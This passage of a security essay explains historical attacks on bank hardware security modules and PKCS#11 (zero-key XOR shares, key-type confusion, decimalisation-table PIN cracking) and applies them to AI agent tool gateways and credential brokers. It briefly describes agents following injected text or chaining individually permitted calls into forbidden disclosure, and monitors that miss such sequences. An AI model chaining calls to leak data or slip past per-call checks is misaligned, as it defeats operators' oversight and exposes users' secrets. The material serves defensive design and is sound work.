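In 1977 IBM launched a range of cash machines that used PINs computed from account numbers. The bank encrypts the account number with a secret PIN derivation key and turns the start of the result into four digits. In an example from Anderson's April 2000 talk, *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, account number 8807012345691715 encrypts to A2CE126C69AEC82D. Replacing the letters in the first four characters with digits gives 0224. If the customer wants 6789 instead, the bank records the digit-by-digit difference, 6565. The bank doesn't need to keep a list of PINs, but anyone who has the key can work out every customer's PIN.

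Bond and Anderson (2001) explain in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* that if banks had kept this key in ordinary software, many programmers and operators could have got at it despite any access controls. Manufacturers built HSMs to prevent this.

The Visa Security Module, a widely used device from the 1980s, also had to protect banks from each other. Visa wanted customers of one bank to be able to withdraw cash from another bank's machines, so PINs would pass through other banks' computers. Visa's rule was that no single employee of any bank in the network should learn any customer's PIN. If employees could learn PINs, they could forge cards, and customers could dispute withdrawals they had made themselves by blaming an insider.

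The device therefore had to accept commands from programs written by the people it was keeping PINs from. It had very little memory, so it stored only a few master keys and returned all other keys to the bank's computer in encrypted form. To use a key, a program passed the encrypted version back as an argument. Below, {K}M means K encrypted under M. A programmer could see {K}M but not K, and could choose which encrypted key to give to which command.

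To limit that choice, the module sorted keys into nine types and accepted only certain types in each command. It marked most types by which master key encrypted the keys. Anderson points out that without such limits, anyone who could reach the device could use its keys freely.

### When the casing holds

Early attacks on hardware security modules were physical. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in Anderson's 2020 textbook, a maintenance engineer could disable a module's sensors on one visit and extract the keys on the next. Manufacturers responded with better casings. IBM's 4758 surrounded its circuits with metal shielding and a membrane that detected cutting. It was the first commercial product to reach the US government's highest level of tamper resistance. Anderson's group at Cambridge never found a way to attack its hardware, but the banking software that most customers ran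 on it accepted sequences of commands that leaked PINs and keys.

Once the casing is secure, an outsider can learn only what the device returns in reply to commands, so the command set determines what information can leak. Anderson, Bond and colleagues (2005), in *Cryptographic processors*, call such a command interface a security API (application programming interface). They say its designer would usually assume that an opponent controls the computer sending the commands.

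### A key share combined with itself

Some cash machines had to check PINs while the network was down, so banks needed a safe way to send them the PIN derivation key. The banks encrypted it under a terminal master key that the machine shared with the bank's module. To keep any one person from working out the terminal key, the module generated two random shares and printed each on a separate sealed mailer. Two people carried the mailers to the machine and typed in the shares, which the machine combined with XOR to form the key.

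The bank's computer needed the same key in encrypted form. Whenever the module printed a share S, it also returned {S}KM, which is S encrypted under KM, a master key inside the module. Another command took two encrypted shares, {S₁}KM and {S₂}KM, and returned {S₁ ⊕ S₂}KM, where ⊕ is XOR.

Anderson noticed that a programmer could supply the same share twice. Any number XORed with itself is zero, so the module returns {0}KM. It accepts this as a terminal master key like any other, but the programmer knows its value. The programmer then calls the command that prepares the PIN derivation key for a cash machine, and supplies the zero key as the machine's key. The module returns the PIN derivation key encrypted under zeros. The programmer decrypts it on another computer and can compute any customer's PIN. (Anderson's talk also describes a slower route that uses the module's yes-or-no verdicts on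 guessed PINs.)

The combining command was reasonable on its own. It reveals neither share, and two independent random shares produce a key that nobody knows. The command that prepares the PIN key was also reasonable, provided that every terminal master key was secret from the programmer. That assumption failed because combining guaranteed secrecy only for different shares, and the module never required the shares to differ.

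A check for equal shares would have stopped this sequence, because XOR gives zero only when its two inputs are the same. But it would have blocked only one way of creating a known key. Bond and Anderson recommend that designers who combine secrets with an arithmetical function check every protocol that depends on that function for side effects.

### Two kinds of key with the same type

The Visa module encrypted terminal master keys and PIN derivation keys under the same master key, KM. It treated them as one type, so any command that accepted one also accepted the other.

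The module had a separate type for communications keys, which cash machines use to authenticate messages. The contents of these messages weren't secret, so the designers thought these keys less valuable and let programmers enter one they chose. The module encrypted the chosen key under another master key, KMC. A translation command could then re-encrypt it under a terminal master key so the bank could send it to a cash machine.

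Mike Bond found that two calls were enough to compute a PIN. In the table, C is a communications key, T a terminal master key, P the PIN derivation key and A a customer's account number.

| Command | Intended use | Use in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a communications key | C goes in, {C}KMC comes out | A goes in, {A}KMC comes out |
| Translate it for a cash machine | {C}KMC and {T}KM go in, {C}T comes out | {A}KMC and {P}KM go in, {A}P comes out |

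The final value, {A}P, is the account number encrypted under the PIN derivation key. Converting it to four digits gives the customer's PIN.

The module already had a command for this calculation, which banks used to print letters telling customers their PINs. As Anderson and colleagues explain, the designers took care to have it send the PIN to a secure printer and not to the program that called it. The translation command did the same calculation but returned the result to the calling program.

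Translation was reasonable for its intended purpose, since encrypting a communications key hides it from anyone listening on the line. But it relied on encrypted values being safe to hand out. They aren't safe with a PIN derivation key, because the result of encrypting with it is the secret. *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets* (Bond, 2001) suggests that this is why the attack was hard to spot. Bond found it with a program that traced how commands could convert one type of value into another. By then, according to Anderson and colleagues, both weaknesses had gone unnoticed for more than a decade.

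### PKCS#11 and the key with two jobs

Both attacks on the Visa module depended on details of one product. In *On the Security of PKCS #11*, Clulow (2003) found a simpler conflict in a general standard, PKCS#11, which lets programs use cryptographic devices from different manufacturers through the same commands. A program refers to each key by a handle, which reveals nothing about the key's value, and each key has attributes that control its use. A key marked "sensitive" must never leave the device in plaintext, and one marked "unextractable" must not leave even in encrypted form.

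Keys sometimes have to leave the device, for instance so that a bank can store them elsewhere or share them with a second device. The device wraps a key for export by encrypting it under another key. Other attributes determine what a key may be used for, such as wrapping keys or decrypting data.

Clulow pointed out that the standard lets these attributes be set independently, so one key, K, can be allowed both to wrap and to decrypt. A program can then have the device wrap a target key under K, producing {target}K. If the program submits this string as ordinary data to be decrypted under K, the device returns the target key unencrypted.

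Wrapping is safe if nobody outside the device can undo the encryption, and decryption is safe if the input really is data. The device can't check the second condition because it can't tell an encrypted key from encrypted data. If the same key is allowed to do both jobs, the safety of each command depends on something the other doesn't check.

Clulow notes that the target key must be extractable, so the attack doesn't contradict the designers' claim about keys marked both sensitive and unextractable. Some of his other attacks do contradict it, using commands that derive one key from another. Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, judge the standard more harshly and say wrap-and-decrypt breaks the promised protection of sensitive keys. The wording supports them, since the standard says that sensitive keys will never leave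 the device in plaintext, whether or not they are extractable. Clulow's qualification is still useful to someone running a device, because making a key unextractable prevents this particular attack.

Focardi and Luccio explain why forbidding any key to have both attributes isn't enough. A program may be able to remove one attribute before adding the other. Two copies of a key may also have different attributes, perhaps on different devices, so checking either copy alone finds no conflict. Clulow attributed this problem to a basic design flaw, which is that a wrapped key has no attached record of its permitted uses.

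The payment industry has since required such a record. The PCI Security Standards Council (2020) requires companies to store encrypted keys in "key blocks", which cryptographically bind each key to its permitted use. The Council's guidance says that if someone alters the stated use, it must be infeasible to use the key. The rule took effect for service providers' internal systems in June 2019, for connections to payment networks in January 2023, and for merchants' systems and cash machines in January 2025, more than two decades after Clulow's paper.

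For PKCS#11, Focardi and Luccio proposed dividing responsibilities among users without removing any commands. Only key managers create the keys that wrap sensitive keys. These wrapping keys can't encrypt or decrypt data, and nobody can export them. A security officer marks them as trusted, and the device wraps sensitive keys only under trusted keys. An attacker who takes over an ordinary application can still send any command, but can't extract a sensitive key. Focardi and Luccio proved this for a model of the standard's core, assuming the key managers and the security officer follow the rules.

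They also complained that the standard's documentation didn't mention the attack. The standards body OASIS published version 3.2 of the standard as a committee specification in November 2025. Dieter Bong's notes on a draft mention a function for authenticated unwrapping, the step that imports a wrapped key. Such a function can help only if applications use it, and it doesn't make it safer to use one key for both wrapping and decryption.

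### When checks on single calls control a sequence

In these attacks, a caller starts with some values, such as account numbers and encrypted keys. Each permitted call uses values the caller already has and adds a reply to them. Repeating this until no call can add anything new gives everything the interface can ever provide, which mathematicians call the closure of the starting values under the commands. Visa's rule required that PINs never be in the closure, but the module's checks applied only to individual calls.

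Checks on single steps can still control the closure, but the designer needs a property that is true at the start, that every permitted call preserves, and that excludes the forbidden result. By induction, such a property remains true after any number of calls. The Visa module's key types were an attempt to establish such a property. Part of the intended property was that nobody outside would know the value of a terminal master key. The combining command didn't preserve it, because one permitted call could produce a key of zeros.

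So per-call checks can help against harmful sequences. But showing that each call is acceptable when judged by its intended purpose doesn't show that the sequence is safe.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in agents. An agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. Each tool's permission check passes, but the confidential content gets out. Their remedy attaches to each value a record of where it may go. Anything made from several values may go only where all of them could go, so combining values never creates new permissions. Each call preserves this property, though Jiang and colleagues claim it only for data movements that their proxy can see.

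*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reduces the problem to three abilities. One agent has A, another has B, and they can obtain C, which the policy forbids, only by combining the two. Wrapping and decrypting can combine in the same way. The paper concludes that better design of the components can't repair the failure. That conclusion is too strong for gateways, since Focardi and Luccio prevented such a failure by ensuring that no key that wraps a sensitive key can also decrypt. The theorem does show that separate tests of what each component can reach are not enough to establish that the whole system is safe.

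Some violations don't appear even in a complete record of one run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) considers policies that two runs can break together, even though each run complies on its own. A monitor that looks at one run at a time and never flags a compliant run will miss all of these violations.

### How the command sets grew

Nobody could have found the Visa module's weaknesses by trying every sequence of commands. It had about 60 commands, and Anderson asked how anyone could be sure that no sequence of 17 would leak a key. Even ignoring the commands' arguments, there are 60¹⁷ such sequences, or about 10³⁰.

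Later devices had more commands because they had to do the work of earlier devices. IBM's 3848, from around 1980, could encrypt files and protect messages between a mainframe and its terminals, but it couldn't properly protect PINs passing between banks. The Visa module added commands for that. IBM's 4758 had to replace both, and its banking software had about 150 commands. Adding one command to a set of 150 creates 301 new ordered pairs for a reviewer to consider, including the new command followed by itself. Anderson was uneasy that IBM advertised the set as "comprehensive", since the point of buying a security processor is that it can't do certain things.

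Customers also asked for custom commands. One bank wanted to give its customers longer account numbers without changing their PINs. Anderson, who had designed its module, supplied a command that took an old and a new account number and returned the adjustment needed to keep the same PIN. He warned the bank to remove the command after the conversion, but it didn't. About eighteen months later, a programmer realised that entering the managing director's account number and his own would give him the difference between their PINs. He told his boss. This single command was reasonable for the one-night conversion but became dangerous, without being combined with any others, because the bank left it in place.

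Backward compatibility caused a more complicated failure in the 4758. As computers got faster, the 56-bit keys of the DES cipher became too short, and banks moved to triple DES. The common version uses a key with two halves. It encrypts with the first half, decrypts with the second and encrypts with the first again. If the halves are equal, two of the steps cancel and the result is ordinary DES, so new equipment can communicate with old. The 4758 would generate keys with equal halves on request. It also stored the halves of each key separately and didn't record which ones belonged together.

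An attacker could therefore generate many keys with equal halves and find two of them by exhaustive search, which is feasible for keys this short. Joining half of one to half of the other produced a key that the attacker knew and the device accepted as a proper triple-DES key. The attacker could then export other keys encrypted under it. Anderson and colleagues calculated that this reduced the number of trials needed to break the system from 2¹¹² to 2⁵⁷, a factor of about 36 quadrillion.

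Old commands were hard to retire. By 2001, according to Bond and Anderson, perhaps 20,000 banks operated more than 600,000 cash machines from over a dozen vendors. New requirements also added commands. *Advanced Cryptographic Engineering*, another chapter of Anderson's textbook, describes one that the payment body EMVCo required so that banks could update customers' smartcards. The command introduced an exploitable flaw into every HSM that implemented it. Some vendors now try to keep a small internal interface clean and put a larger one around it to meet industry standards. Specialist firms also sell firewalls to put in front of HSMs.

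### From security modules to agent gateways

The argument from HSMs to agent gateways depends on six premises.

| Premise | HSM in a bank | Gateway for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The caller can reach the protected thing only through the interface | The casing keeps people out | The sandbox blocks other routes |
| The designer can't rely on the caller's good conduct | A programmer may be dishonest | An agent may follow injected text or find a shortcut |
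| The caller chooses the commands, arguments and order | A program on the bank's computer does so | The model does so through its tool calls |
| Replies can become later arguments | Encrypted keys return to the device | The agent reuses text, files and identifiers |
| The guard judges each call separately | The module checks key types | The gateway checks each call's arguments |
| The policy forbids a result | No employee may learn a PIN | No supplier may see another's invoices |

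If they all hold, approving tools one at a time can't show that the gateway will prevent the forbidden result. A particular gateway may still have no dangerous sequence, but the possibility is hard to dismiss, because the Visa module's designers had a short, exact list of commands and still missed a dangerous sequence of two.

The second premise can apply even to an agent that works faithfully and isn't an opponent. Such an agent may be less likely than a dishonest programmer to look for such a sequence, but the premise requires only that the operator can't count on this. *Agenra* (2026), a system for controlling agents' calls, makes the same assumption as the designers of security APIs and aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent deliberately proposes them.

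The fifth premise is the easiest for an operator to change. The Visa module could store very little, while a gateway can record earlier calls and check each new one against them. *ToolFence* (2026) does this by turning the user's request into a plan before any untrusted text comes in. The plan limits how many times each call may happen and specifies which arguments have fixed values, which must come from a particular earlier result, and which the agent may choose freely. An account number supplied as a communications key would fail a check of where it came from.

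The analogy is weakest where it depends on commands being exactly defined. HSM commands are few and precisely specified, so Bond could write a program to trace their effects. Agent tools are more numerous, many accept and return free text, and their effects depend on outside services that can change without notice. Nobody can list every possible reply from a search tool, and a summary of a confidential document has no master key to mark its type, as a key in an HSM does. An analyst therefore has much less chance of computing everything an agent could obtain.

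The old attacks are also a poor guide to what will go wrong with agent tools. They work because XOR always cancels and decryption always reverses encryption, and most agent tools have no such exact relations. A credential broker that never returns a key, even encrypted, has no equivalent of wrapping. The HSM results therefore give little reason to expect a broker to leak its keys, but more reason to worry that permitted calls will add up to a forbidden disclosure or action, such as the confidential summary in Jiang and colleagues' example.

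The losses also differ. If a PIN derivation key leaks, all of a bank's customers are exposed, and the bank has to reissue their cards and PINs. In one of Anderson's examples, the bank had 11 million customers. A sequence of agent calls may expose only one document. But HSM commands mostly compute values, while an agent's calls can send messages or move money, so a gateway that detects the problem only at the last step may be unable to undo the earlier ones.

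Visa had also stated that no employee should learn a PIN, so researchers could show where the commands failed to uphold that rule. Many gateway operators haven't stated which results they forbid. *Agenra* can take earlier calls into account, but it can't enforce a requirement that nobody has put in its policy.

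## Answers that disclose a withheld value

In the attacks on the Visa module and PKCS#11, the device eventually returned a key or the result of a forbidden calculation. A service can also disclose a secret without returning it, if the caller can ask enough questions about it. When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, the bank's HSM compares it with the correct PIN and replies yes or no. A programmer who could choose how the HSM made this comparison needed about 15 replies to work out a PIN, compared with about 5,000 for ordinary guessing.

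### A table with no secrets in it

The PIN that the module derives from an account number starts out as four hexadecimal digits, each of which is 0 to 9 or A to F. To remove the letters, the module uses a decimalisation table, a row of sixteen decimal digits that gives the replacement for each hexadecimal digit from 0 to F. The usual table, 0123456789012345, leaves 0 to 9 unchanged and turns A to F into 0 to 5. In an example from *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003), the encrypted account number begins 3F7C, which the table converts to 3572.

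Many modules let the calling program supply this table, along with the account number and the PIN to be tested. Their designers didn't treat the table as sensitive because it contains no secret and knowing it doesn't help anyone guess a PIN. A designer who considers only whether outsiders may read the table will overlook the risk of letting the caller change it.

Suppose a programmer supplies the table 0000000100000000, which turns 7 into 1 and every other digit into 0, and tests the PIN 0000. If the derived PIN contains no 7, the module converts it to 0000 and replies yes. If there is a 7 anywhere in it, the reply is no. The module still compares two four-digit numbers, but the programmer has changed the question from "Is the PIN 0000?" to "Is the PIN free of 7s?" (If the customer has since chosen a different PIN, the programmer adds the difference that the bank recorded, which banks didn't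 keep secret either.)

A wrong guess at the whole PIN excludes one of 10,000 possibilities. If the module is asked whether the PIN contains a 7, a "yes" excludes the 6,561 (9⁴) PINs without one, and a "no" excludes the other 3,439.

### Counting the questions

If all PINs are equally likely, someone who tries them one by one needs about 5,000 guesses on average. If each question instead halves the remaining candidates, 10,000/2^q remain after q questions, so reducing them to one takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, questions. The number of questions must be whole, so the best possible strategy needs 13 for some PINs and 14 for others, with an average just under 13.4.

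Bond and Zieliński's simplest method tests for each of the ten digits, then tries every arrangement of those present. It averages about 24 questions but can need 46. Their better method adapts to the answers, with a program choosing the table and trial PIN that come closest to halving the remaining candidates at each step. In their sample run, the first answer showed that the PIN contained neither 0 nor 6, which left 8⁴, or 4,096, candidates. The second answer cut these to 1,695, and the thirteenth identified the PIN as 3491. Over all possible PINs, the method averaged 15 questions and never needed more than 24. According to Focardi's university lecture slides, *Security APIs* (2024), later strategies found automatically by computer lowered the average to 14.47.

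Bond and Zieliński estimated that a typical module could check 60 trial PINs a second on top of its normal work. In a half-hour lunch break, a dishonest programmer could find about 24 PINs by ordinary guessing and about 7,000 with chosen tables. With a withdrawal limit of £300 per card, the possible theft rose from £7,200 to £2.1 million. They also carried out the attack on IBM's 4758 and extracted PINs.

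The same counting applies to any service that answers questions about a secret. If each answer contains k bits, q answers can form at most 2^(kq) different sequences. The caller can't tell apart two secrets that produce the same sequence, so q answers distinguish at most 2^(kq) secrets. To identify one secret among N with certainty, the caller needs kq to be at least log₂(N). This limit holds even if the caller bases each question on earlier answers, because those answers determine the next question, so the choice of question adds no new sequences.

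This limit applies to the best possible questions, and many services allow only much worse ones. By Claude Shannon's standard measure of information, an ordinary guess at a PIN yields about 0.0015 bits on average, while the question about 0 and 6 yields about 0.98, even though both get a one-bit reply. To work out how quickly a service leaks a secret, an operator therefore has to consider which questions callers can ask as well as the size of the answers.

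Comparing a withheld number with chosen values is an especially efficient way to find it. Sabelfeld (2009) gives the example of an electronic wallet that allows a purchase only if it contains enough money. Each attempted purchase reveals whether the balance covers the price, so a program that picks the prices well can find a balance of n bits in n attempts, or any balance below 1,024 in ten.

### When the answer has four digits

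Berkman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *The Unbearable Lightness of PIN Cracking*, found commands that revealed a PIN in one or two calls. One let customers choose their own PINs. It took the encrypted new PIN and an account number, and returned the digit-by-digit difference between the new PIN and the one derived from the account number, for the bank to record. The command didn't check that the encrypted PIN came from the holder of that account.

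Suppose a programmer has an encrypted PIN known to be 1234 and submits it with someone else's account number. If the module returns 8762, the programmer subtracts this from 1234 digit by digit, ignoring borrows, and gets the derived PIN, 3572. The bank's records list this customer's difference as 4344, and adding it to the derived PIN without carrying gives the customer's actual PIN, 7816. This is consistent with the counting limit, because a four-digit answer has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so one answer can be enough to identify a PIN.

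The command also leaked PINs at switches, the computer centres that pass PINs from one bank to another. This contradicted a widespread belief in the industry that commands requiring the key from which a customer's bank derives PINs were harmless without it. Switches don't have that key, but the module will use whatever key it has. If a programmer submits a known PIN and then a customer's encrypted PIN, both with the same account number, each reply is a PIN minus the same unknown number. Subtracting one reply from the other leaves the difference between the two PINs.

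Another of Berkman and Ostrovsky's attacks used only the translation command, which every switch needs to re-encrypt PINs before passing them on. One common format mixes the PIN with the account number before encryption, so two customers with the same PIN normally have different encrypted values. The command could convert a PIN to a format that ignores the account number, and then back to the first format under an account number the caller chose. With all PINs converted to the same account number and key, each of the 10,000 possible PINs has exactly one encrypted value, so a list of these values identifies any PIN that passes through the switch. Clulow had noticed in 2003 that one such list would be enough, but nobody had published an efficient way of making it. Berkman and Ostrovsky's method took 20,000 calls to make the list, and then one or two calls to identify each PIN. They calculated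 that some of their attacks could expose 18 million PINs an hour.

A customer who used another bank's cash machine thus depended on the staff of that bank and of every switch along the way. Schneier (2006), in *Attacking Bank-Card PINs*, reported that Berkman and Ostrovsky had contacted the major card companies and banks and received little response.

### A longer secret

Mannan and van Oorschot's *Weighing Down "The Unbearable Lightness of PIN Cracking"* proposed keeping the real PIN away from switches. In its scheme, salted-PIN, each bank card stores a random number of about 128 bits, called a salt. The cash machine computes a twelve-digit number from the salt, the account number and the typed PIN, and sends that instead of the PIN. The customer still remembers four digits, but an attacker would have to list a trillion possible values. At 5,000 calls a second, roughly the rate implied by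 Berkman and Ostrovsky's hourly figure, making the list would take more than six years, compared with four seconds for the original 20,000 calls.

Anyone with the full list, though, could still find a given customer's number with only two calls and a search. Mannan and van Oorschot also describe an attacker who makes a shorter list and does more work for each account. With a list of a million values, each account needs up to another million calls, which take a little over three minutes at the same rate. The scheme therefore does much more to prevent mass theft than to protect one chosen customer.

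The scheme also doesn't stop a dishonest insider from reusing a customer's encrypted number without knowing what it contains. Mannan and van Oorschot suggest including the cash machine's identity in the calculation, which would limit such reuse to one machine. The scheme requires changes to cards, cash machines and the customer's own bank, but not to switches. Mannan and van Oorschot consider leaving the switches unchanged its main attraction, because a bank can't make sure other companies update their equipment.

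### Error messages as answers

A service may answer questions about a secret even if it has no command for that purpose. A padding oracle does so through its error messages. MITRE's example takes 128 calls per byte on average, rather than one for each of the byte's eight bits, because the caller has to try the 256 possible values one at a time, much as in PIN guessing.

In *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks On Cryptographic Hardware* (2012), Romain Bardou, Graham Steel and colleagues showed that this weakness affected commercial security tokens and smartcards. These devices can import encrypted keys, and some revealed whether a key's padding was valid. For keys encrypted with RSA and an old padding method, a 1998 attack was known as the "million message attack". The 2012 paper reported a new version that needed a median of 15,000 messages. This is still far above the counting limit, which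 for a 128-bit key is in principle as low as 128 yes-or-no answers. The attack needs more because most altered messages have invalid padding, so most of the answers are an uninformative no.

The attack in *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* reveals the imported key but not the device's own private key, according to an FAQ from LSV, the French laboratory where some of the work took place. The attacker needs access to the import command, either through malicious software on the host computer or through a network service that exposes it. The researchers told the affected manufacturers about the attack more than a year before publication. They recommend a newer padding method with a mathematical proof of security, and say the device must offer no other.

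### Who chooses the question?

Noninterference is a strict standard for keeping secrets, under which secret data may not affect public output at all. A PIN check can't meet it, because its reply has to depend on the PIN. Programs like this need declassification, the deliberate release of some secret information. In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification, a condition for doing this safely. As Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic explain in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, an attacker must not be able to affect what information a system releases or whether it releases any. An attacker who tampers with the inputs then learns no more than one who only watches.

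In simplified notation, let f(s, a) be the service's answer when the secret is s and the untrusted caller supplies the inputs a. The service is robust if, for any two secrets s and s′ and any two inputs a and a′,

f(s, a) = f(s′, a) implies f(s, a′) = f(s′, a′).

In other words, if one choice of inputs can't distinguish two secrets, no other choice can either.

*Type-Based Analysis of PIN Processing APIs*, by Centenaro, Focardi and colleagues, applies this condition to the PIN check. In its example, the correct PIN is 9897, and the module receives an encrypted PIN that is either 9897 or 1234. The module rejects both with a certain altered table, but accepts 9897 and still rejects 1234 with the genuine one. The check isn't robust, because changing the table lets the caller distinguish two encrypted PINs that looked the same before.

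The condition is too strict to apply to everything a caller supplies. Even with the genuine table, the guess 1234 distinguishes a customer whose PIN is 1234 from one whose PIN is 5678, but the guess 1111 does not. A check that accepts guesses from an untrusted caller therefore always fails the condition. Myers and colleagues handle such cases by letting the designer endorse particular untrusted inputs, which marks them as allowed to influence the release. Their example is a shop that sells information, where the buyer must be able to choose which item to receive. But Centenaro and colleagues found that endorsing the PIN check's inputs would permit several of the known attacks.

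They instead added a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute. It covers the account number, the encrypted PIN, the table, the recorded difference and the other inputs. The module checks the code first and stops if any input has changed. A caller can still submit a complete set of genuine inputs from another customer's transaction, but can't combine one customer's PIN with a table the caller chose. Centenaro and colleagues proved that the revised command is robust in their model. In that model, each account number has only one PIN, so the proof covers altered inputs but not ordinary wrong guesses.

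Robustness also places no limit on how much a service releases. A module that returned the full PIN to every caller, whatever the inputs, would satisfy the formula. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that robustness doesn't fully settle whether a release is secure. *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, develops a separate condition that restricts what a program may release. According to Sabelfeld, this condition accepts a single comparison with the wallet's balance but rejects the program that extracts the whole balance bit by bit.

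An operator designing a tool for an agent can use the same distinction between inputs. The agent has to choose which invoice to ask about, but the operator usually has less reason to let it choose a threshold, filter or format that changes what a yes answer means.

### Fixing the inputs

The obvious repair for the PIN check is to stop callers from choosing the table. Some banks' PIN methods use only the standard table, so their modules can reject any other. The repair is harder for banks that have their own tables. Bond and Zieliński considered having the module reject tables that produce too few different digits. This would stop tables made of zeros and ones, but not a variant of the attack that makes small changes to the genuine table.

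Focardi's slides give an example of this variant. A customer's encrypted account number begins A472, the standard table turns this into the derived PIN 0472, and adding the recorded difference, 4732, gives the correct PIN, 4104. The caller changes the table so that it gives 1 instead of 0, and resubmits the customer's own encrypted PIN. The module calculates 5104 and replies no, which shows that the derived PIN contains a 0. The caller then lowers the first digit of the difference by one. The module gets 4104 again and replies yes, so the 0 must be the first digit. This variant averages 16.5 calls and doesn't require the caller to know any PIN in advance.

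Bond and Zieliński concluded that only cryptographic protection of the table would restore full security. Focardi and Luccio later argued in *Improving PIN Processing API Security* (2009) that an integrity check on the inputs would need very little change to the cash machine network. IBM now lets banks store approved tables inside the device and reject any request whose table doesn't match a stored one (*Use stored decimalization tables only*). However, this restriction is off by default (*ANSI X9.8 PIN restrictions*), so a bank has to know about the danger to turn it on.

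Fixing the table still leaves the caller with ordinary guessing. At 60 calls a second, 5,000 guesses take less than 90 seconds, so the bank also needs to limit the number of attempts.

It also does nothing about Berkman and Ostrovsky's commands. They advised banks to disable the PIN-change commands on their own modules, even if customers could no longer choose their PINs. Michael McKay, a former HSM designer, commented on Schneier's post that the underlying weaknesses were already known and that switches don't need these commands. Ostrovsky replied that a customer's bank can't prevent staff at someone else's switch from turning the commands back on. McKay thought a module that let staff do this so easily was itself seriously flawed.

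### Limiting calls and shortening answers

The counting limit also shows how much a cap on calls protects a secret. After q answers of k bits each, a caller's chance of guessing the right secret out of N equally likely ones is at most 2^(kq)/N. The table applies this bound to a four-digit PIN and yes-or-no answers.

| Answers allowed | Chance with ordinary guesses | Highest possible chance with chosen questions |
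|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 10.24% |
| 14 | 0.15% | 100% |

A cap of three works well against both ordinary guesses and well-chosen questions. A cap of ten is only slightly weaker against ordinary guesses, but it could give a caller with well-chosen questions a one in ten chance of finding the value. For a command that returns four digits, even a cap of one may be too high. To set a sensible cap, an operator therefore needs to know what questions the service accepts and how long its answers are.

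The cap also has to apply to each secret rather than to each caller, because different callers can combine their answers about the same PIN. It has to cover the whole time the secret is in use, since a daily limit slows the disclosure but earlier answers remain true. A bank can change a PIN and restart the count, but the operator of a gateway that withholds a contract price can't change the price to do the same. Under a permanent cap, however, legitimate callers may use up the allowance, or someone may exhaust it deliberately to shut them out.

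Shortening the answers gives only limited protection. Replacing a four-digit reply with a yes or no cuts the information from 13.3 bits to one, but raises the minimum number of calls from one to only 14. The PIN check already gives nearly the shortest useful answer. The version that Centenaro and colleagues analysed has three possible replies, because it reports a badly formatted PIN separately from a wrong one. Merging the two errors would remove a distinction that callers may not need, but it would not stop the decimalisation-table attack, which needs only a yes or no.

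### What an auditor would see

Banks have traditionally relied on audits to catch dishonest staff, and an audit has a fair chance of noticing 5,000 failed checks on one account. Bond and Zieliński doubted that it would notice 15. Banks didn't necessarily keep central records of PIN checks, and where they did, an auditor would have to find those 15 calls among millions. They also doubted that automatic alarms for repeated failures would help, because a bank can't keep the alarm's rules secret from the programmers who work on its systems. Berkman and Ostrovsky's commands may leave only one or two calls per customer to find.

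These doubts mainly concern audits that count calls. A record that included the decimalisation table would show something odd on the first call, since a bank has no ordinary reason to use a table of almost all zeros. But banks didn't think the table mattered for security, so they had little reason to record or examine it. Once a bank knows the table matters, it can have the module refuse unapproved tables, which is better than finding one in a log after the programmer has learned the PIN.

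## Credential brokers and network sandboxes: use without possession

A credential broker lets an agent use keys without holding them, as a hardware security module does for a bank's programmers. Several companies now sell such brokers. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, for example, describes sandboxes from the hosting companies Cloudflare and Vercel that insert credentials into requests as they leave. Bank programmers could get PINs without ever holding the PIN key, so it matters how much a broker lets an agent do with a key it never sees.

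### One request through a broker

Docker, known for software that runs programs in isolated containers, also offers sandboxes for coding agents. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how its broker handles its still-experimental "custom secrets". Suppose an agent has to call an accounting service.

1. The user stores the real key on their own computer, outside the sandbox. They also specify which hosts may receive it and which request header it belongs in. (Headers are labelled lines that precede a request's main content.)
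2. Inside the sandbox, the variable where programs expect to find the key contains a placeholder, a random string that is worthless elsewhere.
3. A program in the sandbox sends the accounting service an encrypted request with the placeholder in the header. The request has to pass through a proxy on the user's computer.
4. The proxy decrypts the request and compares its destination with the network rules and with the hosts approved for this key. If they match and the placeholder is in the right header, the proxy replaces it with the real key and sends the request on.
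5. The proxy searches the service's reply for the key, masks any copies it recognises and passes the rest to the sandbox.

The proxy can decrypt the request only because the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate. Anthropic's deployment guide notes that without such a certificate, a proxy can't read the encrypted traffic or add anything to it. For services that Docker supports directly, such as GitHub, the proxy writes the whole authentication header, so the program doesn't need to send a placeholder.

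Anthropic has a similar broker for the agents it hosts. *Authenticate with vaults* describes a vault as one end user's collection of credentials, which the developer selects when starting a session. The broker can therefore act under that user's authority, which avoids the problem that Hardy's compiler had. Developers can restrict each key to listed hosts, which Anthropic strongly recommends, and to request headers. Without the header restriction, the broker also replaces placeholders in request bodies. Anthropic warns that this exposes the key more, because agents often assemble request bodies from the content they are working on. Docker's proxy never inserts custom secrets into bodies.

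Placeholders work only if the program sends the key unchanged. Some services, including Amazon's cloud, require the program to use the key to compute a signature for each request. A signature computed from the placeholder is invalid, so something outside the sandbox has to do the signing.

### What the agent loses and what it keeps

When a broker holds the keys, a program that copies everything in the sandbox gets placeholders instead of keys. The operator can also withdraw a key centrally. When a stored key is removed, Docker applies the change to running sandboxes without a restart. Anthropic looks up credentials again periodically during a session, so a deleted key stops working there too. Every use of a key passes through the broker, which can log it and refuse unapproved destinations.

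These gains are substantial because keys are often poorly protected. VentureBeat reported that agents in most production deployments carry their credentials with them, so a compromised agent "takes the keys with it". *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's machine had 12 keys in a start-up file, including keys for GitHub and for the service that ran the model. Two machines had credential files that any user account on them could read. Once the audit found these faults, the company fixed them the same day, but a broker would have prevented them by keeping the keys off those machines.

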